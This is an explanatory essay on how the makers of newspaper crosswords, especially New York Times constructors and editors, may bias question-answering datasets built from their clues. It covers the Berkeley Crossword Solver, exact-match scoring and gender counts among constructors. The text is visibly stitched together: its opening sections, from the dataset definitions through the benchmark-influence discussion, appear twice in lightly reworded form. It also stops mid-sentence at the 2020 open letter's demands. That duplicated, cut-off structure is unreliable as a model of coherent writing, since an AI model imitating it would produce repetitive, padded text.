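# How the makeup of question writers and editors biases question-answering datasets

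## How published puzzles become question-answering data

A question-answering (QA) dataset is a collection of questions paired with accepted answers. Researchers use these datasets to train and test language models, which are programs that predict and produce text. A dataset with a scoring rule is a benchmark, and it lets people compare models on the same questions. Researchers often gather questions instead of writing them, drawing on trivia games, Wikipedia articles, newspaper crosswords and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

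Puzzle writers and editors choose which words, people and events deserve a question, often years before any model is trained on the puzzles. The makers of a dataset are all the people whose choices decide what enters it, from the question writers to the researchers who collect the questions. If the makers are few or resemble one another, their habits may carry over into the questions and then into the models. Crosswords are useful for studying this because newspapers print the writers' names, archives keep the puzzles, and solvers argue in public about what belongs in them.

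Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and hold back the test set for the final measurement.

### From submission to printed clue

An American crossword is a grid of white and black squares with a numbered list of clues. Nearly every white square belongs to two answers, one across and one down, so solvers can check each answer against those that cross it. The person who designs the grid and drafts the clues is called the constructor. Laura Braunstein, a librarian who makes puzzles, told Dartmouth (2018) that she chooses words her audience is likely to be able to work out, so even the first draft reflects a guess about what solvers know.

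An editor then accepts or rejects the puzzle and may rewrite its clues. Will Shortz, who has edited the *New York Times* crossword since 1993, told Lifehacker that more than 125 submissions arrived each week, at least two people looked at each one, and he made the final decision. The newspaper publishes seven puzzles a week. Corry Cropper, a professor of French literature, sent in more than a dozen before one was accepted, according to BYU's *Cracking the Crossword Code*.

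Editors continue to change a puzzle after accepting it. On the day Shortz described to Lifehacker, the editors changed about 60% of the clues in a Sunday puzzle. They replaced the contributor's clue for SALON, "Business that really blows?", with "Business that has cut prices". They replaced other clues that were too easy, too ordinary, or based on trivia that made Shortz think "Who cares?" Shortz estimated that on average about half the clues in the published puzzles were the editor's own. Ten test solvers then tried each puzzle before publication and sent in corrections, and one of them rechecked every word and fact.

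A printed clue can thus have several authors, while the byline names only the constructor.

### Two crossword collections

In 2022 two research teams turned large numbers of these clues into QA data. Both took clues and their solutions out of the grid and treated each clue–answer pair as a question and its answer.

In *Down and Across*, Kulshreshtha, Kovaleva and colleagues (2022) extracted about 578,000 clue-answer pairs from 9,152 daily puzzles, all from the *New York Times* and published between December 1993 and December 2018. They removed duplicates and deleted from the training set any pair that also appeared in the validation or test set, so that a model could not score by recalling it. Their strongest baseline, a model that could look up passages in Wikipedia, gave the printed answer on its first guess for 24% of the test clues. Their ethics section discusses only copyright, but Shortz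 was the editor for the whole period, and if the estimate of one half holds throughout, his office wrote a very large share of the questions.

The Berkeley collection is much bigger. Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Crossword Solving*, gathered clue–answer pairs from 26 sources, among them the *New York Times*, the *LA Times* and *USA Today*. They split the pairs by date:

| Part | Clue–answer pairs | Distinct answers | Years |
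|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6.4 million | 437,800 | 1951–2019 |
| Validation | 30,400 | 17,200 | 2020 |
| Test | 21,300 | 13,400 | 2021 |

Each answer in the training set has between fourteen and fifteen clues on average. The validation and test pairs all come from the *New York Times*, which Wallace and colleagues chose as the most popular and best-checked publisher. Although the collection has 26 sources, systems are therefore evaluated only on puzzles from one newspaper, under one editor.

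The data consists of separate clue-answer pairs because copyright protects complete puzzles, and Wallace and colleagues considered the individual pairs free to use. Taking a clue out of its puzzle also removes the theme, the crossing answers and the byline. The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CrosswordQA* has a number, a clue ("Clean-up target") and an answer ("mess"), but no field for the constructor, the editor, the newspaper or the date. To sort the pairs by author, a researcher would have to match each clue against an outside archive.

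### How the first stage answers a clue

The same team used the collection to train the Berkeley Crossword Solver. Its first stage produces a ranked list of possible answers to each clue without using the grid.

Two neural networks do the work, a clue encoder and an answer encoder. Both begin as copies of BERT, an earlier language model. Each turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. If E_C(c) is the vector for clue c and E_A(a) the vector for answer a, the score for the pair is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

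sim(c, a) = E_C(c) · E_A(a)

Training adjusts the two encoders together so that a clue scores high with its printed answer and low with other answers. To make the task harder, Wallace and colleagues gave every clue a distractor. They searched the training set for similarly worded clues and took the top result with a different answer.

For a new clue, the system computes the score with every answer on its list. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

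P(a | c) = exp(sim(c, a)) / Σ exp(sim(c, a′))

The sum runs over every answer a′ on the list. If the list held only three answers, with scores of 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The list contains only the 437,800 answers in the training set. Wallace and colleagues limited it this way because they wanted sensible candidates for hard clues rather than confident nonsense. But about 4% of the answers in the test set never occur in training, so the first stage cannot propose them, however good the encoders are. That is two or three answers in a puzzle of 60 to 80 clues.

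Later stages can sometimes repair the gap. Belief propagation passes probabilities between the clues and the squares they share until the letters settle. A local search then changes one or two letters at a time, and a second model, which works letter by letter and has no fixed list, scores the results. In one *New York Times* puzzle, the solver failed to find FAUCI, the answer to "Immunologist Anthony". It began with EUACI, moved to ELUCI and then to NAUCI, and stopped there. The same wrong N left the crossing answer, BIG IFS, as BIG INS.

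Wallace and colleagues put this error down to the passage of time, since the training clues stop in 2019, just before the pandemic made Anthony Fauci famous. The example shows that an answer's absence from the training data can cause an error, whatever the reason for the absence, but it is not evidence of bias against any group. A singer or a dish that no constructor used before 2020, or that editors always cut, would be missing in the same way. Wallace and colleagues did not break down the unseen 4% by subject, so it is unclear from their figures how often that happened.

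The solver is now outdated. In 2021 a hybrid of its question-answering model and an older program, Dr.Fill, outscored all 1,033 human entrants at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. Three years later, *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) paired the general-purpose model GPT-4 Turbo with a search procedure and, without any crossword training, filled 48 of 100 Monday *New York Times* grids without an error. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that general-purpose models can now solve a whole championship cryptic crossword, the British kind with wordplay in every clue, from a single prompt. Models like these write their answers freely instead of choosing from a closed list, so that restriction applies to one design from 2022 and not to language models in general.

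### Many authors and varied authors

Wallace and colleagues argue that crosswords make a good test, and they call their data diverse in part because "thousands of different constructors" wrote it. They add that experts write and validate the clues, unlike the questions in many crowdsourced datasets. But in their ethics statement they warn that "a lack of diversity among puzzle constructors and editors" may influence which clues appear. They cite the fact that only 21% of *New York Times* crosswords had at least one woman among their constructors, and a January 2019 puzzle that was criticized for having a racial slur as an answer. They thought the potential for harm was limited because few people would deploy a crossword solver, but noted that the concern might matter more to researchers who use the clue-answer pairs for question answering in general.

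Both descriptions can be true, because the number of authors and the variety among them are separate quantities. Suppose women write a share p of the clues that name a person, and that the person named is a woman in a share w of women's clues and a share m of men's. Across the dataset, the share of these clues that name a woman is then

R = p·w + (1 − p)·m

The formula does not include the number of authors. Going from a hundred constructors to several thousand makes R vary less from one sample to the next, but it does not raise or lower R unless p changes too. A skew among authors affects R only if w and m differ, so p makes no difference if women and men choose the same names.

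Editors complicate this. If an editor writes a share e of the clues, and a share s of those that name a person name a woman, then

R = (1 − e)·[p·w + (1 − p)·m] + e·s

In a made-up example where w is 40% and m and s are both 25%, raising p from 21% to 50% would lift R from about 28% to 32.5% if there were no editor. If an editor wrote half the clues, the same change would lift R only from about 26.6% to 28.75%, half as much. Rewriting on the scale that Shortz described could therefore hide a good deal of variety among constructors, or add variety that they lacked. There are also far fewer editors than constructors. XWord Info's *New York Times Crossword Editors* counts 27,827 daily puzzles since 1942 and only four full-time editors.

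Size is also commonly confused with variety in datasets that have nothing to do with crosswords. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers had presented them as more diverse. The makers gave an explicit reason for needing diverse data for only 52.9% of the datasets, and some treated scale as diversity. "Diversity" also has several legitimate meanings. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) lists the content of the data, the demographics within it and the background of the annotators as separate definitions, and notes that papers do not always specify which definition they use. The Berkeley collection clearly has varied content, with seventy years of popular culture from 26 sources, but the ethics statement calls into question the variety of its makers' backgrounds.

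### Three ways a benchmark can influence a model

Constructors' choices affect the Berkeley system most directly through training. Its encoders learned from the 6.4 million clue-answer pairs, which included many clues for the names that constructors used often. The first stage could give only answers that appeared in those pairs, so it could never give a name that constructors had not used.

A benchmark can also affect models that never train on it, because developers keep the versions that score well. Wallace and colleagues tuned the settings of their solver's first stage on *New York Times* clues from 2020, which favored the version that did best on one newspaper's style. Chatterjee later built a solver out of existing commercial models and used a fixed set of 463 clues from the London *Times* mainly to choose between designs. If a set of clues leaves out a subject, a version that is poor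 at that subject loses no points.

Crossword pairs are usually scored by exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer is the same string as the one in the answer key. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used this rule, along with a looser version that ignores accents, punctuation and spaces. Under exact match, a model gets no credit for answering LECTURER where the constructor wanted PROFESSOR, or NANNA where the constructor wanted GRANNY, both errors that Saha and colleagues describe. The rule is fair in a grid, since only one of the two words fits the squares. But when the pair is used as a standalone question, the constructor's choice of word determines which answer counts as correct. The key can also go out of date. Kulshreshtha and colleagues point out that the answer to "President of Brazil" depends on when the puzzle appeared.

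In *CulturalCrosswords*, Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues (2026) built 53 crosswords from riddles that volunteers or workers had contributed in 42 languages. They looked separately at 962 clues with more than one acceptable answer. On those clues, telling models the length of the answer raised their agreement with the official answer by 22.8 percentage points, but the gain was only 8.4 points when the other acceptable answers also earned credit. Much of the apparent improvement seems to have come from models picking the expected form of an answer rather than finding a valid answer where they had none before.

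## How published puzzles become question-answering data

A question-answering (QA) dataset is a collection of questions paired with accepted answers. Researchers use them to train and test language models, which are programs that predict and produce text. A dataset with a scoring rule is a benchmark, and it lets people compare models on the same questions. Researchers often gather the questions instead of writing them, drawing on trivia games, Wikipedia articles, newspaper crosswords and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

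Writers and editors chose which words, people and events to ask about in published puzzles, often years before any model was trained on the questions. The makers of a dataset are everyone whose choices decide what enters it, from question writers to the researchers who collect the questions. If the makers are few or resemble one another, their habits may carry over into the questions and then into the models. Crosswords are a good place to look for this because newspapers print the writers' names, archives keep the puzzles, and solvers argue in public about what belongs in them.

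Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers to fit the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and hold back the test set for the final measurement.

### From submission to printed clue

An American crossword is a grid of white and black squares with a numbered list of clues. Nearly every white square belongs to two answers, one across and one down, so crossing answers help check each other. The constructor designs the grid and drafts the clues. Laura Braunstein, a librarian who makes puzzles, told Dartmouth (2018) that she chooses words likely to be within her audience's reach, so a guess about what solvers know shapes the puzzle from the first draft.

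An editor then accepts or rejects the puzzle and may rewrite its clues. Will Shortz, who became editor of the *New York Times* crossword in 1993, told Lifehacker that more than 125 submissions arrived each week, at least two people looked at each one, and he made the final decision. The newspaper publishes seven puzzles a week. Corry Cropper, a professor of French literature, sent in more than a dozen before one was accepted, according to BYU's *Cracking the Crossword Code*.

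Editors rewrite many of a puzzle's clues after accepting it. On the day Shortz described to Lifehacker, the editors changed about 60% of the clues in a Sunday puzzle. They replaced the contributor's clue for SALON, "Business that really blows?", with "Business that has cut prices". They replaced other clues because they were too easy or too ordinary, or because they relied on trivia that made Shortz think "Who cares?" Shortz estimated that on average about half the clues in the published puzzles were the editor's own. Before publication, ten test solvers tried each puzzle and sent in corrections, and one of them rechecked every word and fact.

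A printed clue can thus have several authors, while the byline names only the constructor.

### Two crossword collections

In 2022 two research teams published large collections of these clues as QA data. Both used clue–answer pairs without the grid, treating each clue as a question and its solution as the answer.

In *Down and Across*, Kulshreshtha, Kovaleva and colleagues (2022) extracted about 578,000 clue-answer pairs, all from 9,152 daily *New York Times* puzzles published between December 1993 and December 2018. They removed duplicates and deleted from the training set any pair that also appeared in the validation or test set, so that a model could not score by recalling it. Their strongest baseline, a model that could look up passages in Wikipedia, gave the printed answer on its first guess for 24% of the test clues. Their ethics section deals only with copyright, but Shortz was the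 editor throughout this period. If the estimate of one half holds for all of it, his office wrote a very large part of the questions.

The Berkeley collection is much bigger. Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Crossword Solving*, gathered clue–answer pairs from 26 sources, among them the *New York Times*, the *LA Times* and *USA Today*. They split the pairs by date:

| Part | Clue–answer pairs | Distinct answers | Years |
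|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6.4 million | 437,800 | 1951–2019 |
| Validation | 30,400 | 17,200 | 2020 |
| Test | 21,300 | 13,400 | 2021 |

Each answer in the training set has an average of 14 to 15 clues. The validation and test pairs all come from the *New York Times*, which Wallace and colleagues chose because they considered it the most popular and best-checked publisher. Although the collection draws on 26 sources, it therefore evaluates systems only on clues from one newspaper, under one editor.

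The data consists of separate clue-answer pairs because of copyright. Complete puzzles are legally protected, but Wallace and colleagues considered the individual pairs free to use. Separating a clue from its puzzle also removes the theme, the crossing answers and the byline. The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CrosswordQA* has a number, a clue ("Clean-up target") and an answer ("mess"), but no field for the constructor, editor, newspaper or date. Anyone who wanted to sort the pairs by author would have to match each clue against an outside archive.

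### How the first stage answers a clue

The same team used the collection to train the Berkeley Crossword Solver. Its first stage produces a ranked list of possible answers to each clue without using the grid.

Two neural networks do the work, a clue encoder and an answer encoder. Both begin as copies of BERT, an earlier language model. Each turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. If E_C(c) is the vector for clue c and E_A(a) the vector for answer a, the score for the pair is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

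sim(c, a) = E_C(c) · E_A(a)

Training adjusts the two encoders together so that a clue scores high with its printed answer and low with other answers. To make training harder, Wallace and colleagues gave every clue a distractor, which they chose by searching the training set for similarly worded clues and taking the top result with a different answer.

For a new clue, the system computes the score with every answer on its list. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

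P(a | c) = exp(sim(c, a)) / Σ exp(sim(c, a′))

The sum runs over every answer a′ on the list. If the list held only three answers, with scores of 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The list contains only the 437,800 answers in the training set. Wallace and colleagues set this limit deliberately, to get sensible candidates for hard clues instead of confident nonsense. But about 4% of the answers in the test set never occur in training, so the first stage cannot propose them, however good the encoders are. A typical puzzle has 60 to 80 clues, so it has two or three such answers.

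Later stages can sometimes repair the gap. Belief propagation passes probabilities between the clues and the squares they share until the letters settle. A local search then tries changing one or two letters at a time, and a second model, which works letter by letter and has no fixed list, scores the results. In one *New York Times* puzzle, the solver failed to recover FAUCI, the answer to "Immunologist Anthony". It began with EUACI, moved to ELUCI and ended with NAUCI. Because the F in FAUCI was also the F in BIG IFS, that answer became BIG INS.

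Wallace and colleagues attribute the FAUCI error to timing, because the training clues stop in 2019, just before the pandemic made Anthony Fauci famous. The error is therefore not evidence of bias against any group, but it does show that an answer's absence from the training data can cause a mistake, whatever the reason for the absence. A singer or a dish would also be missing if no constructor used it before 2020 or if editors always cut it. Wallace and colleagues did not break down the unseen 4% by subject, so their figures cannot show how often that happened.

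In 2021 a hybrid of the solver's question-answering model and an older program, Dr.Fill, outscored all 1,033 human entrants at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, but the solver is now dated. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) paired the general-purpose model GPT-4 Turbo with a search procedure and, without any crossword training, filled 48 of 100 Monday *New York Times* grids without an error. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Darmok* that general-purpose models can now solve a whole championship cryptic crossword, the British kind that hides wordplay in its clues, from a single prompt. These models write their answers freely, so the closed list is a feature of one 2022 design, not of language models in general.

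### Many authors and varied authors

When arguing that crosswords make a good test, Wallace and colleagues call their data diverse, in part because "thousands of different constructors" wrote it. They add that experts write and validate the clues, unlike the questions in many crowdsourced datasets. But their ethics statement warns that "a lack of diversity among puzzle constructors and editors" may influence which clues appear. It notes that only 21% of *New York Times* crosswords had at least one woman among their constructors, and that a puzzle from January 2019 drew criticism for having a racial slur as an answer. Wallace and colleagues thought the potential for harm was limited because few people would deploy a crossword solver, but noted that the issue might matter to researchers who use the clue-answer pairs for question answering in general.

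Both descriptions can be true, because the number of authors and the variety among them are separate quantities. Suppose women write a share p of the clues that name a person, and that the person named is a woman in a share w of women's clues and a share m of men's. Across the dataset, the share of these clues that name a woman is then

R = p·w + (1 − p)·m

The number of authors does not appear in the formula. Going from a hundred constructors to several thousand makes R vary less from one sample to the next, but does not otherwise change R unless p, w or m changes too. A skew among authors affects R only if w and m differ, so p makes no difference when women and men name women equally often.

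Editors complicate this. Say that an editor writes a share e of the clues, that a share s of the editor's clues name a woman, and that p now describes only the clues that constructors wrote. Then

R = (1 − e)·[p·w + (1 − p)·m] + e·s

In a hypothetical case where w is 40% and m and s are both 25%, raising p from 21% to 50% would lift R from about 28% to 32.5% if there were no editor. If an editor wrote half the clues, the same change among constructors would lift R only from about 26.6% to 28.75%, half as much. Rewriting on the scale that Shortz described could therefore hide much of the variety among constructors, or add variety that they lacked. There are also far fewer editors than constructors. XWord Info's *New York Times Crossword Editors* counts 27,827 daily puzzles since 1942 and only four full-time editors.

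Some makers of other kinds of datasets also confuse size with variety. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers had presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and some makers treated scale as diversity. The word "diversity" also has several legitimate meanings. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes the content of the data, the demographics within it and the background of the annotators, and notes that papers do not always make clear which one they mean. The Berkeley collection has varied content, covering some seventy years of popular culture from 26 sources, but its ethics statement calls into question the variety of its makers' backgrounds.

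### Three ways a benchmark can influence a model

Published puzzles influence a question-answering system most directly through training. The 6.4 million clue-answer pairs determined both the weights of the Berkeley encoders and the list of answers that the first stage could give. The encoders had many clues to learn from for names that constructors used often, but the first stage could not answer with a name that constructors had never used.

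A benchmark can also affect models that never train on it, because developers keep the versions that score well. If the benchmark leaves out a subject, a version that is poor at that subject loses no points. Wallace and colleagues tuned the settings of their first stage on *New York Times* clues from 2020, so they chose the version that did best on one newspaper's style. Chatterjee later built a solver from existing commercial models and used a fixed set of 463 clues mainly to choose between designs.

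A common scoring rule for crossword pairs is exact match, which gives credit only when the model's answer is the same string as one in the answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used it, along with a looser version that ignores accents, punctuation and spaces. Under exact match, a model gets no credit for answering LECTURER where the constructor wanted PROFESSOR, or NANNA where the constructor wanted GRANNY; Saha and colleagues give both examples. The rule is fair in a grid, since only one of the two words fits the squares. But when the pair is used as a standalone question, only the constructor's choice of word determines which answer counts as correct. The key can also go out of date. Kulshreshtha and colleagues point out that the answer to "President of Brazil" depends on when the puzzle appeared.

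*CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it can matter to credit only the official answer, using 53 crosswords built from crowdsourced riddles in 42 languages. On 962 clues with more than one acceptable answer, telling models the answer's length raised their agreement with the official answer by 22.8 percentage points. When the other acceptable answers also earned credit, the gain was only 8.4 points. Much of the apparent improvement seems to have come from models picking the expected form of an answer rather than finding a valid answer where they had none before.

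### From makers to score

The idea that the makers' backgrounds bias a benchmark is a chain of separate claims:

makers → selection → text → model → score

Crossword datasets start with the people who construct and edit the puzzles. Editors choose which puzzles to accept and which clues to rewrite, and researchers later choose which newspapers and years to collect. These choices affect which words, people and themes appear in the resulting clue-answer pairs. Researchers then use the pairs to train models or choose between them, scoring each model's answers against the answer key.

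Any link between a puzzle's makers and a model's answers can fail. Constructors of different backgrounds may choose the same names, or an editor may remove the differences between them. A model may also learn from so much other text that a few million clues hardly matter. The last link is hard to test, because a model with gaps from its training questions will score well on test questions with the same gaps. Counts of bylines and of names in clues describe the makers and the text separately. To connect the two, researchers need a comparison, such as one between clues that different constructors wrote for the same editor.

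The mix of clue types also limits the effect of a skew in which people are chosen. Wallace and colleagues sorted 200 *New York Times* clues by hand and found that 37% called for knowledge of history, science, popular culture or other trivia. Another 33% were definitions, 14% relied on common sense, and the rest were wordplay, stock phrases and references to other clues. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used different categories on 1,000 clues and found a similar total, with 33.4% factual and 4.2% historical. Some knowledge clues are about people, such as "Architect Frank" (GEHRY), but others name nobody, such as "Birds on Minnesota state quarters" (LOONS). The choice of people therefore mainly affects, at most, roughly a little over a third of clues. Other kinds of bias can also appear in the remaining clues, since a slur can be the answer to a definition.

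## Who writes and edits newspaper crosswords

Most counts of crossword makers cover only gender, and only at the *New York Times*. The longest series comes from David Steinberg, who presented it at the 2014 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. Women made 35% of the puzzles under Will Weng and Eugene Maleska, the editors from 1969 to 1993, and 19% under Will Shortz, according to an essay by the constructor Anna Shechtman quoted in The Billfold's *Men Are Dominating Crossword Puzzles, If That’s a Thing You Can Do* (2014).

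Estimates of women's share under Margaret Farrar, the first editor (1942–1969), are rougher. In Ravishly's *Does The New York Times Crossword Puzzle Have A Sexism Problem?* (2014), Shortz put it at about 35% after looking through a couple of volumes of puzzles she had edited. Others have said about half for the 1960s and 1970s, a figure that the puzzle-review blog Diary of a Crossword Fiend traced to a constructor's look at several random weeks from 1967 and 1979. Those weeks may not have been typical, since Steinberg's count for the Weng and Maleska years, which include 1979, was well below half. Shechtman writes in *How Crossword Puzzles Can Challenge the Patriarchy* that women created most crosswords between 1913 and the 1960s, but she is describing crosswords in general, so women could still have been a minority at the *Times*.

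Princeton Alumni Weekly reported around 2020 that women had made about 20% of *Times* puzzles since 1993. The share was 13% in 2017 and 15% in the first months of 2018, according to a post by Shortz reprinted in PuzzCulture's *Publish More Women!* The Fordham Observer (2020) gave 13% as the lowest yearly figure of the Shortz era. The share then rose, and The New Republic reported in 2022 that around 30% of the previous two years' puzzles had at least one female constructor.

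The number of women rose as well. The Daily Princetonian's *On diversity in crosswords* counted 89 female constructors in the *Times* in 2018–2019 and 148 in 2020–2021, an increase of about 66%. The *Times* also published more constructors overall. The yearly totals in XWord Info's *Modern Era Constructor Debuts* add up to 329 for 2018–2019 and 433 for 2020–2021, a 32% increase, though these sums count anyone published in both years of a period twice. The number of women therefore grew about twice as fast as the total.

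According to the same list, women were 19% of 52 first-time constructors in 2017, 41% of 32 in 2019 and 36% of 88 in 2024, the latest full year. The number of new women still rose from about 13 in 2019 to about 32 in 2024. In the incomplete entry for 2025, women were 25% of 63. These percentages tend to be higher than women's share of puzzles, because a newcomer counts once while an established constructor may publish ten puzzles in a year.

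XWord Info's *18 puzzles by women in 2026* (2026) covers the year only through February 23, the 54th day. At one puzzle a day, puzzles by women make up one third of the total so far.

From 1993 to 2019, women's yearly share of *Times* crossword bylines stayed between 13% and 27%, according to The Fordham Observer. The data that Kulshreshtha and colleagues collected stops in 2018, just before the share rose. The Berkeley collection has training clues up to 2019 and test clues from 2021, when the share was around 30%.

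### Other newspapers

Erik Agard, a constructor who became crossword editor of *USA Today* in 2019, counted puzzles by women at several outlets up to April 29, 2018, and PuzzCulture published the results. Study Hall's *How the New York Times Crossword Became Too Big to Fail* (2021) includes a tally for 2020 by the solver Matt Gritzmacher, which also counts non-binary and gender non-conforming constructors.

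| Outlet | Period | Share of puzzles | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | January–April 2018 | 9.1% (9 of 99) | Agard |
| *New York Times* | January–April 2018 | 14.3% (17 of 119) | Agard |
| *Los Angeles Times* | January–April 2018 | 26.1% (31 of 119) | Agard |
| *New York Times* | 2020 | 25% | Gritzmacher |
| *The New Yorker* | 2020 | 50% | Gritzmacher |
| *USA Today* | 2020 | 69% | Gritzmacher |

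The *Times* takes open submissions, whereas *The New Yorker* had a group of ten constructors in 2021. Its puzzle editor, Liz Maynes-Aminzade, said in Nieman Lab's *The New Yorker leans into crossword puzzles online and, now, in print* (2021) that she and a colleague had begun by picking their favorite constructors, partly in response to the sameness elsewhere. Shechtman helped recruit the group and was aiming for gender parity. With so few constructors, the gender balance depends largely on whom the editors choose.

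Steinberg became editor of Universal Crossword, which supplies puzzles to newspapers, at the end of 2018 and started a program that paired mentors with new constructors from underrepresented groups. According to Study Hall, women wrote or co-wrote an average of 19% of Universal's puzzles from January to May 2019 and 40% in June. The jump suggests that an editor who looks for women constructors can find them quickly, though the 40% figure covers only one month.

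### Race, age and income

No one has comparable figures for race. The New Republic pointed out that XWord Info does not track it, and a commenter on Diary of a Crossword Fiend gave a likely reason: readers can usually guess gender from a first name, but not race. Most of the available evidence comes from people in the field. Agard told The New Republic that the gains in diversity had gone largely to white women and white gay men. When the *Times* ran a week of puzzles by women in March 2020, the constructor Kameron Austin Collins noticed that six of the women were white, which a count by gender alone would not show.

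*The Daily Princetonian* reported, without giving numbers, that more Black constructors published in the *Times* in 2021 than in 2018 or 2019, helped by a Black Constructors' Week that the constructor Yacob Yonas organized.

The only figures for constructors' ages are Shortz's impressions, which aren't based on a survey. He told Ravishly in 2014 that the average constructor was around 55 when Shortz started and was by then closer to 40. He later told Smithsonian Magazine that the average had fallen from the early 50s in the 1990s to the mid-30s.

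Income is even less well documented, although pay and free time clearly affect who can take part. The New Republic reported that regular contributors earned $750 for a weekday *Times* puzzle in 2022, with a lower rate for a constructor's first two. Ross Trudeau, the most published *Times* constructor of 2021, had 11 puzzles that year, seven of them collaborations. If he split those fees equally, he earned at most $7,125. The constructor Will Nediger guessed that maybe 20 people in the world make a living from constructing. *USA Today*, which had the highest share of women in Gritzmacher's tally, paid only $100 a puzzle, according to Agard.

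Mentors teach the unwritten rules, usually for free, and personal ties affect who gets a mentor. Aimee Lucido learned from friends at Brown University, where she knew two of Shortz's former interns. Early in the pandemic she took on three Black constructors as mentees, but all three dropped out, saying they had no time. Her partnership with an actress she met through a college friend lasted and led to four *Times* puzzles. Agard also co-founded an online directory to match mentors with people from underrepresented groups. Daniel Okulitch, a white opera singer, asked a question in its Facebook group and heard from a veteran constructor who was a fan of his singing. Okulitch has since published three *Times* puzzles.

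### Who submits and who gets in

The *Times* now receives about 200 puzzles a week for seven places, according to *Cookie Duncan ’24 Cracks the Grid* (Wilson, 2026). Its editors get no demographic information from the people who submit. Shortz has said that the share of women is low because few of them send puzzles in. In 2018 he went through 260 recent submissions and found 33 by women, or 12.7%, almost the same as their 13% share of the puzzles published in 2017.

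His comparison amounts to an estimate of relative acceptance rates. If women send in a share q of the submissions and make a share p of the published puzzles, then their acceptance rate divided by men's is

A = (p / q) ÷ [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

With p at 13% and q at 12.7%, A is about 1.03, which is practically equal treatment. But the sample of 260 submissions is small enough that the 95% margin of error on q is about four percentage points either way, so A could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 1.58. Shortz also compared one batch of submissions with puzzles published in an earlier year. His count is good evidence against a very large bias in acceptance, but weak evidence about a moderate one.

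It also takes the pool of submissions as given. Elizabeth Gorski, who had published more than 200 puzzles in the *Times*, stopped submitting in 2015 because of the sexism she said she had encountered and the paper's failure to publish women in equal numbers. Her absence in 2018 would have lowered q without making the acceptance rates look worse. Yonas told Study Hall that new constructors burn out when they wait three months for a rejection.

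Shortz reasonably countered in Ravishly that women edit most crossword magazines, and that those magazines also publish far more puzzles by men than by women. But at the magazine publisher Penny/Dell, where most editors are women, women made 16 of the 30 puzzles in its subscription service from January to May 2018, according to PuzzCulture, a puzzle company's blog. The editor's gender probably matters less than whether the editor looks for new puzzle makers, as Steinberg did.

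Another explanation is Steinberg's suggestion, reported in The Nation's *Puzzling Women*, that computer-aided construction had drawn in a more male, technical crowd. In 2014 the constructor Patrick Merrell surveyed 104 constructors and found almost no difference between men and women in their use of computers. He also found that harsh reviews bothered men slightly more than women. But his survey could not settle either point, because it missed anyone who had given up constructing over software or criticism.

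### The average solver

Editors must guess what solvers know. Rachel Fabi, a constructor and reviewer, told Nieman Lab that the *Times* would explain rejections by saying the "average solver" would not know something, and that the phrase suggested a white man in his 50s. A standard like this can filter out content even when editors know nothing about who submitted a puzzle, because it applies to the words in the grid.

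The best-documented case is from 2014, when Gorski put DELPY in a puzzle, with a clue about the actress Julie Delpy, and Shortz changed it to DELTA, "What a big mouth might have". He told Ravishly that he preferred words everyone knows to names that only some people know, and that neither he nor his male assistant had heard of her. The names BRUCE LEE and BERNINI stayed in the grid. Shortz's rule is sensible for a puzzle, since an unfamiliar name can leave a solver stuck, but he relied on what two people knew to judge what a very large audience would know.

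When Shechtman was 20, Shortz rejected one of her puzzles and listed MALE GAZE among the unworthy entries. The Rumpus' *A Puzzling Gender Gap* (2014) published an extract in which she wrote that a woman or a younger editor might have counted that entry in the puzzle's favor. Amy Reynaldo, who runs Diary of a Crossword Fiend, told Ravishly that an unnamed male editor rejected a puzzle with Norse gods hidden in phrases, such as LOKI in HELLO KITTY, because he thought Hello Kitty was too obscure.

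Rejections like these are anecdotes from people unhappy with a decision, and editors presumably also reject plenty of obscure baseball and opera references without anyone complaining. A fair test would need the full list of rejected entries, which no newspaper publishes. Lucido's complaint in Vice's *New York Times Crossword Constructors Are Fighting Against its Systemic Bias* is more useful because it compares similar answers. She objected that editors treated the hockey player ORR as common knowledge but not the nail polish brand OPI, and preferred IED to IUD. All four answers have three letters, so length cannot explain the preference.

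Selection also happens before an editor sees a puzzle. Agard told The New Republic that when a Latino constructor suggested a theme about chopped cheese, a New York sandwich, mostly white members of the mentoring group called it a nonstarter. They may have predicted the editors' taste correctly, but a count of submissions leaves out any puzzle that its maker abandons at that stage.

The newspaper also has a commercial reason to be cautious. The *Times* reprints old crosswords in books, and Study Hall cited a writer who said Shortz prefers puzzles that will not go stale. References that have been familiar for decades are better suited to reprinting than recent ones, and older solvers are more likely to know them.

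### The 2020 open letter

On March 27, 2020, a group of constructors and solvers published a letter to Eric von Coelln, the executive director of puzzles at the *Times*. Nearly 600 people eventually signed it. The group was responding to an article in *The Atlantic* by Natan Last, a *Times* constructor, about how editors removed minority voices from puzzles, and to Claire Muscat's resignation as a test solver. According to the letter, the *Times* had told Muscat that her main role was to catch content that might offend women, and had asked her not to comment on anything else.

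The letter argued that the imagined solver affected puzzles twice, when editors chose them and again when they rewrote the clues. As examples of entries that editors had called too "niche", it gave MARIE KONDO, the writer on tidying, and the rapper FLAVOR FLAV. It made three demands:

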